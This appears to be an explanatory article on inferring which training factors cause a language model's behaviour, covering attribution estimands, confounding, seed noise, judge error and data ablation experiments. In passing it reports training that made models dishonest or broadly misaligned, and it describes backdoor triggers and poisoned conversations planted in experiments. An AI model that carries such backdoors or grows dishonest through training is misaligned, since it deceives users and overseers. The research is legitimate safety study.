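# Inferring which training factors cause a model's behaviour

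## Training factors, behaviours and causal questions

Inferring which training factors cause a model's behaviour means working out what in a machine-learning model's training made it act as it does, for example why it refuses medical questions or tends to lie. A training factor is anything about the training that could have been different, such as one document, everything from one website, a label or a reward. Most research on the problem is called training data attribution, which scores each training example or group of examples by its effect on some measured behaviour. People want these scores to debug models, choose data and decide what to pay those who supply it.

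Safety researchers also want to trace behaviours to their causes because the responsible data can look harmless. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases. Training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century, and a business-skills dataset used for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

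### How training works

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. It takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. For text the usual loss is the average of

−log P(token | the tokens before it)

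so a model that gave probability 0.5 to the token that really came next pays 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 pays 4.6. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one per parameter, for how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A parameter update takes a short step the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old; B)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and B is a mini-batch, a small random selection of the training examples. Using the whole corpus to find the gradient before each step would take far too much computation. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the gradient of a random mini-batch varies but on average equals the gradient over the whole corpus.

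Each document therefore affects the model through a small update to the parameters, made when its batch is processed and starting from the values left by all earlier updates. The final parameters hold the accumulated result, with no record of which part came from which document.

Developers train language models in stages. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a convenient example because the institute released the data and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) along with the final versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, during which the model learns to predict the next token. The model then goes through midtraining on 100 billion tokens, with a higher proportion of mathematics, code and question answering, followed by training on long documents.

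The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to prompts. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a two-stage version, in which developers first train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method in the Olmo 3 recipe, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

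Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes its own responses, called rollouts, and each one gets a score, which for Olmo 3 often comes from a program that checks the answer. The updates then make high-scoring responses more probable. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of learning "online" because it produces its training data along the way, so nobody could have listed that data in advance.

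### What "why" leaves open

The candidate causes in such a pipeline vary widely in size. A training factor can be a single preference label or the whole preference stage, which a developer could have left out. It can also be a term in the reward, such as a bonus for short answers, or a property of millions of documents, such as how polite they are or which word they open with.

The question "Why did the model do this?" can be answered only after specifying a training factor, a change to that factor and a behaviour measure, which is the number used to represent the behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a question about a drug dose. Deleting the refusals from its fine-tuning data, or skipping reinforcement learning, might substantially change the refusal rate over a thousand medical prompts while barely changing the probability of this particular refusal.

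Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from this looseness. They define influence by a behaviour, an intervention on the data, and a process that turns the altered data into an altered model, such as full retraining or a single extra update. They tested a classifier of clothing images that was simple enough for them to compute each version of influence almost exactly. Changing any of the three components could change how the training examples ranked by influence, so approximation error cannot fully explain the disagreement.

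The same thing happened when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on science questions, some with planted wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. Attribution scores based on the answer token found the wrong answers with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Scores based on the loss over the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13, but they did better than the answer-token scores at finding the mismatched explanations.

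In reinforcement learning, a causal question about a rollout must also specify whether the later training data stays fixed, because a model that had never been updated on that rollout would have gone on to write different ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes training the altered model on the recorded later data from letting that model collect new data, and gives a small example in which the two effects have opposite signs. The same rollout can therefore count as helpful or harmful depending on this choice, which many descriptions of the problem omit.

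### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a notation for questions of this kind. Let d be a training dataset and Y(d) the behaviour measure after training on d. The effect of having used d instead of d′ is

Y(d) − Y(d′)

The two terms, Y(d) and Y(d′), are called potential outcomes. Normally the developer observes only Y(d), because they trained on d and never on d′. The unobserved outcome, Y(d′), is the counterfactual. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, follow the statistical literature in calling this missing observation the fundamental problem of causal inference. Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. This variation is called seed noise, and because of it the quantity of interest is usually an average over runs, E[Y(d) − Y(d′)]. The exact quantity someone sets out to estimate is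 called the estimand.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, apply the notation to a single passage x. They write Y_c(x; g) for the log-probability that checkpoint c gives to x when x appeared in training at step g, and Y_c(x; ∞) for the log-probability it would have given if x had never appeared. They define memorisation of x as the difference between the two. The saved checkpoints provide only the first value, so Lesci and colleagues use passages held out of training to estimate the average effect for a whole batch. Estimating the effect for a single passage would require much stronger assumptions.

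A developer can train a model again from the same starting point with altered data, though this may be too expensive. This is an advantage over a doctor, who cannot return a patient to their earlier state and try a different treatment.

### Four estimands that people confuse

Let D be the dataset the developer really used. Each of these changes to it defines a different effect.

| Change | Estimand |
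|---|---|
| Remove one example z | Y(D without z) − Y(D) |
| Remove a group S | Y(D without S) − Y(D) |
| Reweight z slightly | the slope dY/dε at ε = 0, where ε is extra weight on the loss of z |
| Rewrite z as z′ | Y(D with z′ in place of z) − Y(D) |

An example's leave-one-out effect is the effect of removing it alone from the training data. This effect can be zero for every member of a group that matters a great deal. If exactly two documents state some fact, deleting either one changes little, because the model can still learn the fact from the other, but deleting both removes the fact. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites near-duplicates as the reason that adding up individual scores gives a wrong estimate of a group's effect.

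Removing an example is a special case of reweighting it. In a dataset of N examples, each has weight 1/N in the average loss, so removing one means setting ε, the change in its weight, to −1/N. The slope describes only the effect of very small changes in weight. Influence functions estimate this slope from gradients, without retraining. People often read the estimate as the effect of deletion, and it may be close to that, but Li and colleagues found that even the exact effects of deletion and upweighting ranked examples differently in their small classifier.

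Rewriting differs most from the rest, and *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) measures the difference. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary chat and 6,849 rows of bad advice, then repeated the run with 1,712 of those rows either deleted or replaced by correct answers to the same prompts. The share of coherent answers that were misaligned was 28.5% with the original data, 26.8% after deletion and 19.5% after rewriting.

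Deleting the 1,712 rows lowered the misalignment rate by 1.7 percentage points (not clearly different from zero, with three runs per condition), while rewriting them lowered it by 9.0. Both figures are legitimate measures of the rows' effect, but they answer different questions. Deletion left more than 5,000 bad rows in place, which were apparently enough to produce nearly the whole effect. Rewriting removed the same rows and also added 1,712 examples that taught the opposite. When Epifano deleted the rows and added correct answers to new medical prompts, the misalignment rate was between the other two, at 23.1%, which suggests that a good part of the improvement from rewriting came from the new content.

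Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar contrast in four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by influence score and measured how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses raised or lowered the rate as intended, and changed it more than rewriting random examples did. A weak effect from deleting an example is therefore poor evidence that the example can't affect a behaviour.

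### Confounding

Suppose a developer trains twenty models on different mixtures of data, some of which contain a lot of text from a patient helpline. Helpline text is unusually polite and nearly all of it is medical. The models trained on more of it are more cautious about medicine, telling users to see a doctor more often. An analyst who scores every document for politeness will find that politeness in the data correlates with caution in the model.

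Now suppose that only the medical content affects medical caution. Adding millions of polite words about gardening would not change it. The helpline's share of the mixture is a confounder because it determines how much polite text a model is trained on and also affects caution through the medical text. Training a hundred more models on mixtures of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the false conclusion that politeness causes caution.

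Feder and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an imagined classifier that learns to diagnose patients from the records of several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common a disease is and how their staff write, so the classifier comes to rely on formatting.

Randomly assigning documents to training mixtures makes their presence independent of the potential outcomes, a condition called ignorability. Without random assignment, the analyst has to compare like with like, for example polite medical text with blunt medical text, and assume that no other confounder remains. The comparison also requires that both kinds of text exist, a condition called positivity. If every polite document is a medical one, no statistical adjustment can separate the two properties. Finally, "polite" has to mean one thing. If formal courtesy and warm reassurance share that label but have different effects,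 "adding politeness" has no single outcome, which violates the condition statisticians call consistency.

### Cause and resemblance

Searching the training data for text that resembles an output can find the output's origin when a model recites a passage. It doesn't work as a general method, because it can return similar documents that had no effect on the output and miss influential ones that don't resemble it.

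Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers datasets that read like ordinary training material and asked which behaviour each one induces in a model. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model reached 86% on the same 64 datasets, so the text contains some evidence of its effect that people don't easily see. Ye and colleagues had looked for data with surprising effects, and the effects of ordinary datasets are presumably easier to predict.

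Li and colleagues found the opposite error. They planted a backdoor in their science-question model, using a trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer in certain contexts. They also added harmless examples with the same trigger and correct answers. A method that ranks training examples by similarity flagged 21% of these harmless examples, compared with 10% for random choice. The method was still much better than chance at finding the poisoned examples, so similarity is a reasonable way to find candidate causes but a bad way to establish that a particular example caused the behaviour.

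A stronger test is to change the suspected training factor and retrain the model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, noticed that forcing the model Olmo-3-7B to begin its response with a paragraph break and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. In the midtraining data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. To test whether this correlation was causal, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and trained again from the same checkpoint, with the same seed and data order. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the forced opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, which shows that the association in the data had caused the effect.

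Removing "okay" from the midtraining data gave a less clear-cut result. The probability that the model would begin a response with "Okay" on its own fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million after retraining, but responses forced to begin with the word still scored 38.3%. The "okay" in the data therefore greatly affected how often the model opens that way, but apparently had little effect on how well it reasons afterwards, probably because the cue already worked before midtraining began.

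### Why the inference is hard

There are far more candidate factors than researchers could test with separate training runs. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost of roughly 2.75 million dollars. About nine of those days went on the stages after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe for fine-tuning and preference training, with 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Repeating nine days of training for each fine-tuning example, with that example left out, would occupy the cluster for more than 50,000 years. No budget would cover testing every possible group of examples as well.

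The observations are also noisy. Epifano's three runs on the unmodified data gave misalignment rates of 28.2%, 29.6% and 27.6%. That two-point spread is larger than the average effect of deleting 1,712 rows of bad advice.

Effects also change during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures how strongly different kinds of text move a model towards its final parameters. It reports that literature has more influence early in pretraining, and scientific and technical text has more later. Luo and colleagues found that some rewritten examples had a large effect early in fine-tuning that then faded, while the effect of others was still growing at the later checkpoints. Giving each example a single score assumes stationarity, meaning that the example's effect stays the same over the period studied. These results give reason to doubt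 that assumption.

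## Measuring a behaviour when training and evaluation are noisy

Causal claims about training rely on comparing measurements of a behaviour across models, and each measurement is noisy. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model refuses medical questions. They write a set of prompts, sample the model's responses, and use a second language model, the judge, to mark each response as a refusal or an answer. The model might refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. An equally reasonable set of prompts might have drawn more refusals. The judge mislabels some responses. There is also seed noise, which is variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed.

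### Sampled responses and the choice of prompts

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the first two sources with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the average score between prompts + average variance between responses to one prompt

At one extreme, a model with a 20% refusal rate refuses each prompt with a probability of 20%. At the other, it always refuses a fifth of the prompts and never refuses the rest. With one response to each of 100 prompts, the estimated rate has a standard deviation of 4 points in both cases. With ten responses to each of ten prompts, the standard deviation is still 4 points in the first case but rises to 12.6 in the second, where repeated responses add no information. A developer who cares about medical questions in general should therefore add more prompts before adding more responses per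 prompt. Wang points out that the variance from the choice of prompts drops out if only the prompts on the list matter, as in an exam with published questions.

Giving both models the same prompts helps too, since a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level if the analyst treats their scores as unrelated. By Wang's figures, comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many responses to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

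All these error bars describe two finished models. They can show that one model refuses more often than the other, but not that the training data caused the difference, because retraining either model might reverse it. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), paired tests over individual test items distinguished several of the fine-tuned models on chrF++, a score for how closely generated text matches a reference text, but intervals based on the variation between seeds distinguished none of them.

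### Seed noise and the number of runs

To attribute a difference to the data, the developer trains several models with the training factor and several without it. Each group of runs is an arm of the experiment. If both arms have k runs, and every run has its own seed and its own independent sample of responses, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

2(σ²_seed + σ²_sampling) / k

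For a behaviour with rate p and n responses per run, σ²_sampling is p(1 − p)/n. More responses per run reduce only this second term, while more runs reduce both.

Take a behaviour rate near 20%, 100 independent responses per run and a seed standard deviation of 3 points. The sampling standard deviation is 4 points, so the variance of one run's result is 9 + 16 = 25 and its standard deviation is 5 points. Now suppose the developer wants to detect a 5-point effect with 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the experiment should detect a real effect of that size four times in five, and should report an effect only one time in twenty when there is none. The number of runs per arm is then

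k = 2(σ²_seed + σ²_sampling)(1.96 + 0.84)² / 5²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The answer is about 16.

| Responses per run | Sampling standard deviation | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 points | 46 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 16 |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 7 |
| No limit | 0 | 6 |

Increasing the number of responses from 100 to 1,000 reduces the number of runs needed per arm by nine. Adding more responses beyond that reduces it almost no further, because seed noise alone makes about six runs per arm necessary. The formula also assumes that the standard deviations are known, and estimating them from the same runs requires roughly one more run per arm.

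If one training run uses as much of the budget as R responses, the most efficient design collects about √(R × p(1 − p)/σ²_seed) responses per run. With the figures above and R = 10,000, that is a little over 1,300.

A seed standard deviation of 3 points is a reasonable assumption. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The standard deviation was about 4.4 points, and no change to the data or training recipe in the same study had a larger effect. At that level of noise, detecting a 5-point effect would take 13 runs per arm.

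Few developers can do enough runs to measure seed noise well, and a poor estimate of it makes the power calculation unreliable. If results are roughly normal, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times an estimate from three runs. With six runs, the range is about 0.6 to 2.5 times. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so even then it could be wrong by a factor of six. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), on speech models, estimates from six seeds that detecting one difference between accents would take 94 seeds per configuration, which it takes to mean more than anyone will train. For another measure, the requirement fell from five seeds to one when the training audio increased from 460 to 960 hours, so an estimate borrowed from a different training set-up may be badly wrong.

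Pooling seed variances is a partial remedy. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. It repeats the runs for only five of them and pools their seed variances. For overall scores, it counts a difference between two runs as real only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs that differ only in seed. With a seed standard deviation of 3 points and no sampling noise, a difference below about 8 points would not count as real.

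The same arithmetic applies to Epifano's test of deleting bad medical advice from the training data. The runs on the original data had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the runs after deletion varied as much, reliably detecting the 1.7-point effect would have taken about six runs per arm, and Epifano had three. Rewriting the same rows had a much larger effect, which three runs were enough to detect.

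### Mislabelled factors and unreliable judges

More runs don't correct a measurement that is wrong on average. The effect of such an error depends on whether it is in the measurement of the outcome or of the factor, and on whether it is related to the other variable.

Random error in the outcome is the mildest kind of measurement error. Suppose a judge scores politeness from 0 to 100 and its errors average out to zero in both arms of the experiment. The errors add variance, which widens the confidence interval around the estimated effect, but the estimate is still right on average.

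Errors in the label for the factor are more damaging. Suppose a classifier sorts documents into polite and blunt, and the developer trains one arm on each pile. The classifier's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of documents labelled polite that really are polite. Its negative predictive value (NPV) is the share labelled blunt that really are blunt. The first arm then has a true polite share of PPV, and the second has 1 − NPV. If the behaviour changes in proportion to the polite share, and the classifier's mistakes are otherwise random,

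apparent effect = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true effect

With a PPV of 0.8 and an NPV of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.75, so a true effect of 8 points appears as 6 points. An experiment designed for 80% power would have only about 56%, and would need 1.8 times as many runs to get back to 80%.

The loss can be far worse for a rare factor. A classifier that catches 90% of polite documents and wrongly flags 5% of blunt ones has a multiplier of 0.85 when half the corpus is polite. When only 1% is polite, most of the documents it flags are blunt, and both the PPV and the multiplier fall to 0.15. A developer could easily conclude that a rare kind of document has no effect, when the measured effect is small because most of the flagged documents are misclassified.

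The epidemiology paper *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* notes that, in simple cases, random mislabelling lowers power without raising the chance of finding an effect where none exists. A larger share of the findings will still be false, because there are fewer true ones. If 5 of 100 candidate factors have real effects, a search with 80% power at the 5% significance level yields about 4 true findings and 5 false ones. Lowering the power to 56% reduces the true findings to about 3 and leaves the number of false ones unchanged.

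The most dangerous error is one whose rate differs between the arms. Epidemiologists call it differential, and Keogh, Shaw and colleagues (2020), in *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, treat it separately from error that is the same in both groups. Automated judges are an obvious place to look for it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate that a judge reports, on average, as

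reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

Here θ is the true rate. For refusals, sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge marks as refusals, and specificity is the share of real answers that it marks as answers. If both are the same in the two arms, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 would report true refusal rates of 20% and 25% as 22% and 26.25%, reducing the measured difference from 5 percentage points to 4.25.

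Now suppose that the training factor has no effect on refusals but makes the model's answers more hedged, and that the judge misclassifies some hedged answers as refusals. Its specificity is 0.95 in the arm without the factor and 0.90 in the arm with it. If the true refusal rate is 20% in both arms, the measured rates are 22% and 26%. The 4-point difference is due entirely to judge error, and training more models would narrow the interval around it without removing it.

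Fiedler found errors of this kind in real comparisons. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When the model Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3), because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. On mathematics the two models were almost equally accurate, but Gemma scored 4.6 points lower with the same judge, again with an interval that excluded zero.

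The usual correction starts from a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from such a sample. The analyst can then solve Fiedler's equation for θ. This works for a comparison only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. When Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to the biology results, the estimated difference grew from 12.7 to 33 points, both in the wrong direction. A different correction, which used human labels for each model separately, got the direction right but estimated the difference at 14.9 points, three times its true size. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the judge is this poor.

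Two arms trained from the same starting point probably resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen, so the judge's error rates on them may be closer. But changes in training data often alter a model's style along with its behaviour. The only way to find out whether the change in style has affected the judge's accuracy is to have people label responses from both arms.

### When the effect of one example is too small

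The effect of a single training example is usually tiny compared with seed noise. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) tested how often the true effect of removing one example can be distinguished from that noise. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain without each training image in turn. One training set had 150 handwritten digits from MNIST, which they paired with 900 test images to give 135,000 training-test pairs. Another had 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, which they paired with 500 test images to give 250,000 pairs.

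Nguyen and colleagues trained ten models on each dataset with the image in question and ten without it, keeping the last five checkpoints of each model. They then tested whether removing the image changed the loss on the test image by more than the variation between the resulting 50 models would explain. When the runs differed in their random initialisation, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, both above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

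When the ten runs shared an initialisation and differed only in how the images were grouped into batches, the average for the digits was 0.025. Initialisation was therefore the larger source of noise. Larger models did worse. With the initialisation still fixed, a vision transformer (a much bigger image model) had an average of 0.786 on the same 150 digits, and almost none of its pairs showed a stable effect. On the full MNIST set of 60,000 images, the small network's average over 1,000 pairs was 0.761.

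These average p-values are better for comparing the set-ups than for judging any one of them. A well-calibrated test gives p-values that average 0.5 when nothing has an effect, so an average of 0.7 or more suggests that the test was miscalibrated. Checkpoints from the same run are also not independent samples. Still, the conclusion that most single-image effects could not be distinguished from noise doesn't depend on the exact figures.

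Estimates that need less compute than retraining also varied between runs, or understated how much the effect varied. Influence functions gave average p-values of 0.352 and 0.575 when the initialisation varied, much like retraining. A score based on the angle between two gradients gave 0.003 for the digits, but Nguyen and colleagues regard that stability as overconfidence, because the effect it was meant to estimate was unstable. They advise using attribution only for pairs whose effect is large and consistent compared with the variation between runs. Finding these pairs takes repeated training, and they say attribution cannot be used if there are none.

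### Effects on the whole distribution of outcomes

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, interpret the same noise differently. They treat the model from a training run as a random draw from a distribution determined by the dataset, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. Under this definition, a single example can have an effect that isn't visible in any individual run.

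They checked this on small networks that predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They trained 500 models on all the data, each with a different seed, and another 500 for each of four examples, with that example removed. They also predicted the effect of each removal by differentiating through the steps of training. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual models and rose towards 90% for averages over seeds, but only with hundreds of seeds. Four examples are very few, though the result fits the power formula. By that formula, with a seed standard deviation of 3 points and unlimited responses, detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 14,000 runs per arm.

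Treating outcomes as a distribution can also capture effects that an average misses. Two datasets could each give an average refusal rate of 20% across training runs. With the first, every run produces a model that refuses about 20% of prompts. With the second, four runs in five produce a model that never refuses, and the fifth produces one that always does. The difference matters to someone who trains and releases a single model. This is a practical concern in reinforcement learning, where a result can flip from one seed to the next.

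Let X be the behaviour measure after a run on the full data and Y the measure after a run without example z. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define three versions of the influence of z:

- mean influence: E(X) − E(Y)
- variance influence: Var(Y) − Var(X)
- Wasserstein influence: W₂(X, Y), roughly the smallest typical distance by which one would have to shift the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other

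In an artificial curve-fitting problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example with the largest mean influence was not the one with the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the latter changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of different runs much more scattered. They then used influence functions on an MNIST classifier to look for images that affect the variance of an output but hardly affect its mean. Retraining without these images reduced the variance and left the mean nearly unchanged.

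They also removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and ranked the subsets by each kind of influence. On MNIST, the top tenth by the size of the mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence had 54% of their members in common. For mean and variance influence the overlap was 11%, about what chance would produce, and on the concrete data it was 8%. An analyst who ranks data by its average effect will therefore learn almost nothing about which data make training unpredictable. Estimating variance influence without retraining is hard, however. In the concrete and MNIST benchmarks, every method except differentiating through training did poorly at it, including the influence functions that had succeeded in picking out individual MNIST images. (Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a link between influence functions and this distributional view.)

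Giving both arms the same seed can reduce seed noise if the matched runs stay similar, because their shared variation then cancels, much as it does with shared prompts. The experiment that replaced "okay" with "chicken" could keep the seed and data order fixed because it changed words and left every document in place. Deleting a document, however, may move later documents into other batches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that training is so chaotic that a tiny change can lead to a very different model even with all the randomness fixed. An effect measured at one seed may also be specific to that seed.

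One experiment used influence scores to choose 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to remove from a vision transformer's training data, to improve the model's accuracy. Scores averaged over ten seeds led to larger improvements, on average, than scores calculated separately for each seed and applied to that same seed.

### Choices to make before attribution

The developer should choose the test prompts first, without reference to the original model's responses. Most inquiries begin because one model did something surprising, but some of those responses were due to chance in sampling or to that model's seed. A model retrained on exactly the same data would probably show the behaviour less often on the same prompts, and an analyst who had also deleted some documents would wrongly credit the deletion. Using new prompts avoids part of this problem, and comparing against new training runs on the unmodified data,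 instead of the original model, avoids the rest.

At the same stage, researchers should settle on the judge, its exact instructions, and a plan for people to label some responses from each arm. Someone who tests 20 independent combinations of prompts and judge, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant effect when no real effect exists.

The number of runs needed depends on the seed noise and the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest change in behaviour that would alter a decision. A negative result is hard to interpret if this smallest effect is not stated. In the worked example, three runs per arm would give a 95% interval of at least 8 points either side of the estimate, so there could be a large effect even if the difference were not significant. If detecting the smallest effect of interest would take more runs than the budget allows, the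 developer can use a less noisy measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal instead of a yes-or-no count, or test a larger group of documents, whose combined effect should be easier to see.

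## Experiments that vary the training data

In the helpline example, the share of helpline text determined both how polite and how medical a training mixture was, so nobody could tell which property made the models cautious. A developer can break such a link by deciding at random what each model trains on. Suppose they toss a coin before each run and add the helpline text only if it lands heads. The toss doesn't depend on anything else about the run, so the runs with the text and the runs without it differ, apart from chance, only in the text and its consequences. Writing Z = 1 for a run with the text and Z = 0 for a run without it,

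E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The left side is the difference between the average measurements in two groups of runs, which the developer can observe. The right side is the average causal effect. The two are equal even if there are confounders the developer has never thought of, and the standard error accounts for any imbalance that arises by chance.

The experiment measures only the effect of what the coin toss decides. Here the toss decides whether a run includes the whole helpline source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of politeness from that of medical content. To study politeness alone, the developer could prepare a polite and a blunt version of the same medical texts and toss a coin to choose which version each run gets.

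The assignment also must not depend on results. If a developer adds mathematics data whenever a model's mathematics score lags, the runs with the most mathematics data will tend to be the ones that did badly. In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of a data mixture as a causal problem and draw their experimental mixtures independently of any outcome. They advise a weaker interpretation of the estimates if mixtures are adjusted in response to training or evaluation results.

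The compute an experiment needs depends mainly on the number of training runs. A single run that randomly includes or excludes each of a million documents still produces only one model and one refusal rate.

### Changing one factor

The simplest experiment is an ablation, in which the developer trains the model with and without a factor and compares the results. Pretraining each version from scratch is expensive, but the developer can often restart from a checkpoint saved shortly before the behaviour appeared. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a recipe for this and tries it on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

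Their first study concerned facts that link two names, such as France and Paris. They selected facts that the model first got right at a certain checkpoint and never got wrong afterwards. They searched the stretch of training data just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both names. They replaced these documents with unrelated ones from the following stretch, went back to the earlier checkpoint and trained again for 500 steps (150 for the larger model). They kept the learning rate and the order of the remaining documents the same, and ran each condition five times.

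Replacing the documents that mentioned both names, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the stretch of training data, lowered accuracy on the selected facts. Accuracy was still 31 to 67 points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the larger replacement probably did not just damage the model in general. Documents that mention both names therefore help to teach the fact, but they are not its only source. Some of the remaining knowledge may also have come from earlier data, which was not changed in the experiment.

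For exam questions, where there may be no pair of names to look for, they used search methods to find relevant documents. On a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% after they replaced the documents that a keyword search ranked highest, but only to 59.4% when they chose the documents with a method that compares numerical representations of meaning. The keyword search found more influential documents on every test they tried. Moving relevant documents forward from the next stretch of data raised the larger model's accuracy on one set of questions from 13.6% to 53.7%.

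Nadkarni and colleagues compared all these results with fresh runs on the unmodified data. The comparison mattered because retraining alone changed the models' answers. The original checkpoints had answered all the selected questions correctly, but models retrained on the same documents in the same order got only 78% to 90% of the exam questions right. The researchers attribute this variation to the way training is spread across processors.

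### Ten experiments in one run

Some questions need a full pretraining run, but several experiments can share one run if each concerns a different behaviour. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model once on 210 billion tokens. The experiments altered 3.7 billion tokens in total, or 1.8% of the data. One added texts about invented people and places, another added the answers to benchmark questions, and a third added poisoned conversations that teach the model to repeat its prompt when it sees a trigger phrase. The comparison model started from the same parameters and trained on the same batches without the alterations. The run took 15 days on eight processors. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

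The method assumes that the experiments don't interfere with each other. Let Y_i(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set S of experiments. The assumption is that

Y_i({i}) and Y_i({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every set T of the other experiments. Checking this directly would require a separate pretraining run for each combination, so Bordt and Pawelczyk devised a cheaper test. They took an existing checkpoint and trained it for 100 more steps, with the data from one experiment making up about 1% of the tokens. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment gives a table of how much each one affects the outcomes of the others, and they added a row for training on all the experiments' data together.

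To see whether the test could detect interference, the researchers first applied it to benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Among their own experiments they found no significant interference, and versions of the test with 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models gave similar results. However, the test could miss an interaction that takes longer than 100 steps to develop. It also didn't work for an experiment on whether models can complete texts that don't appear word for word in their training data, because that experiment depends on keeping certain texts out of the whole training run, and the checkpoint had already been trained on them.

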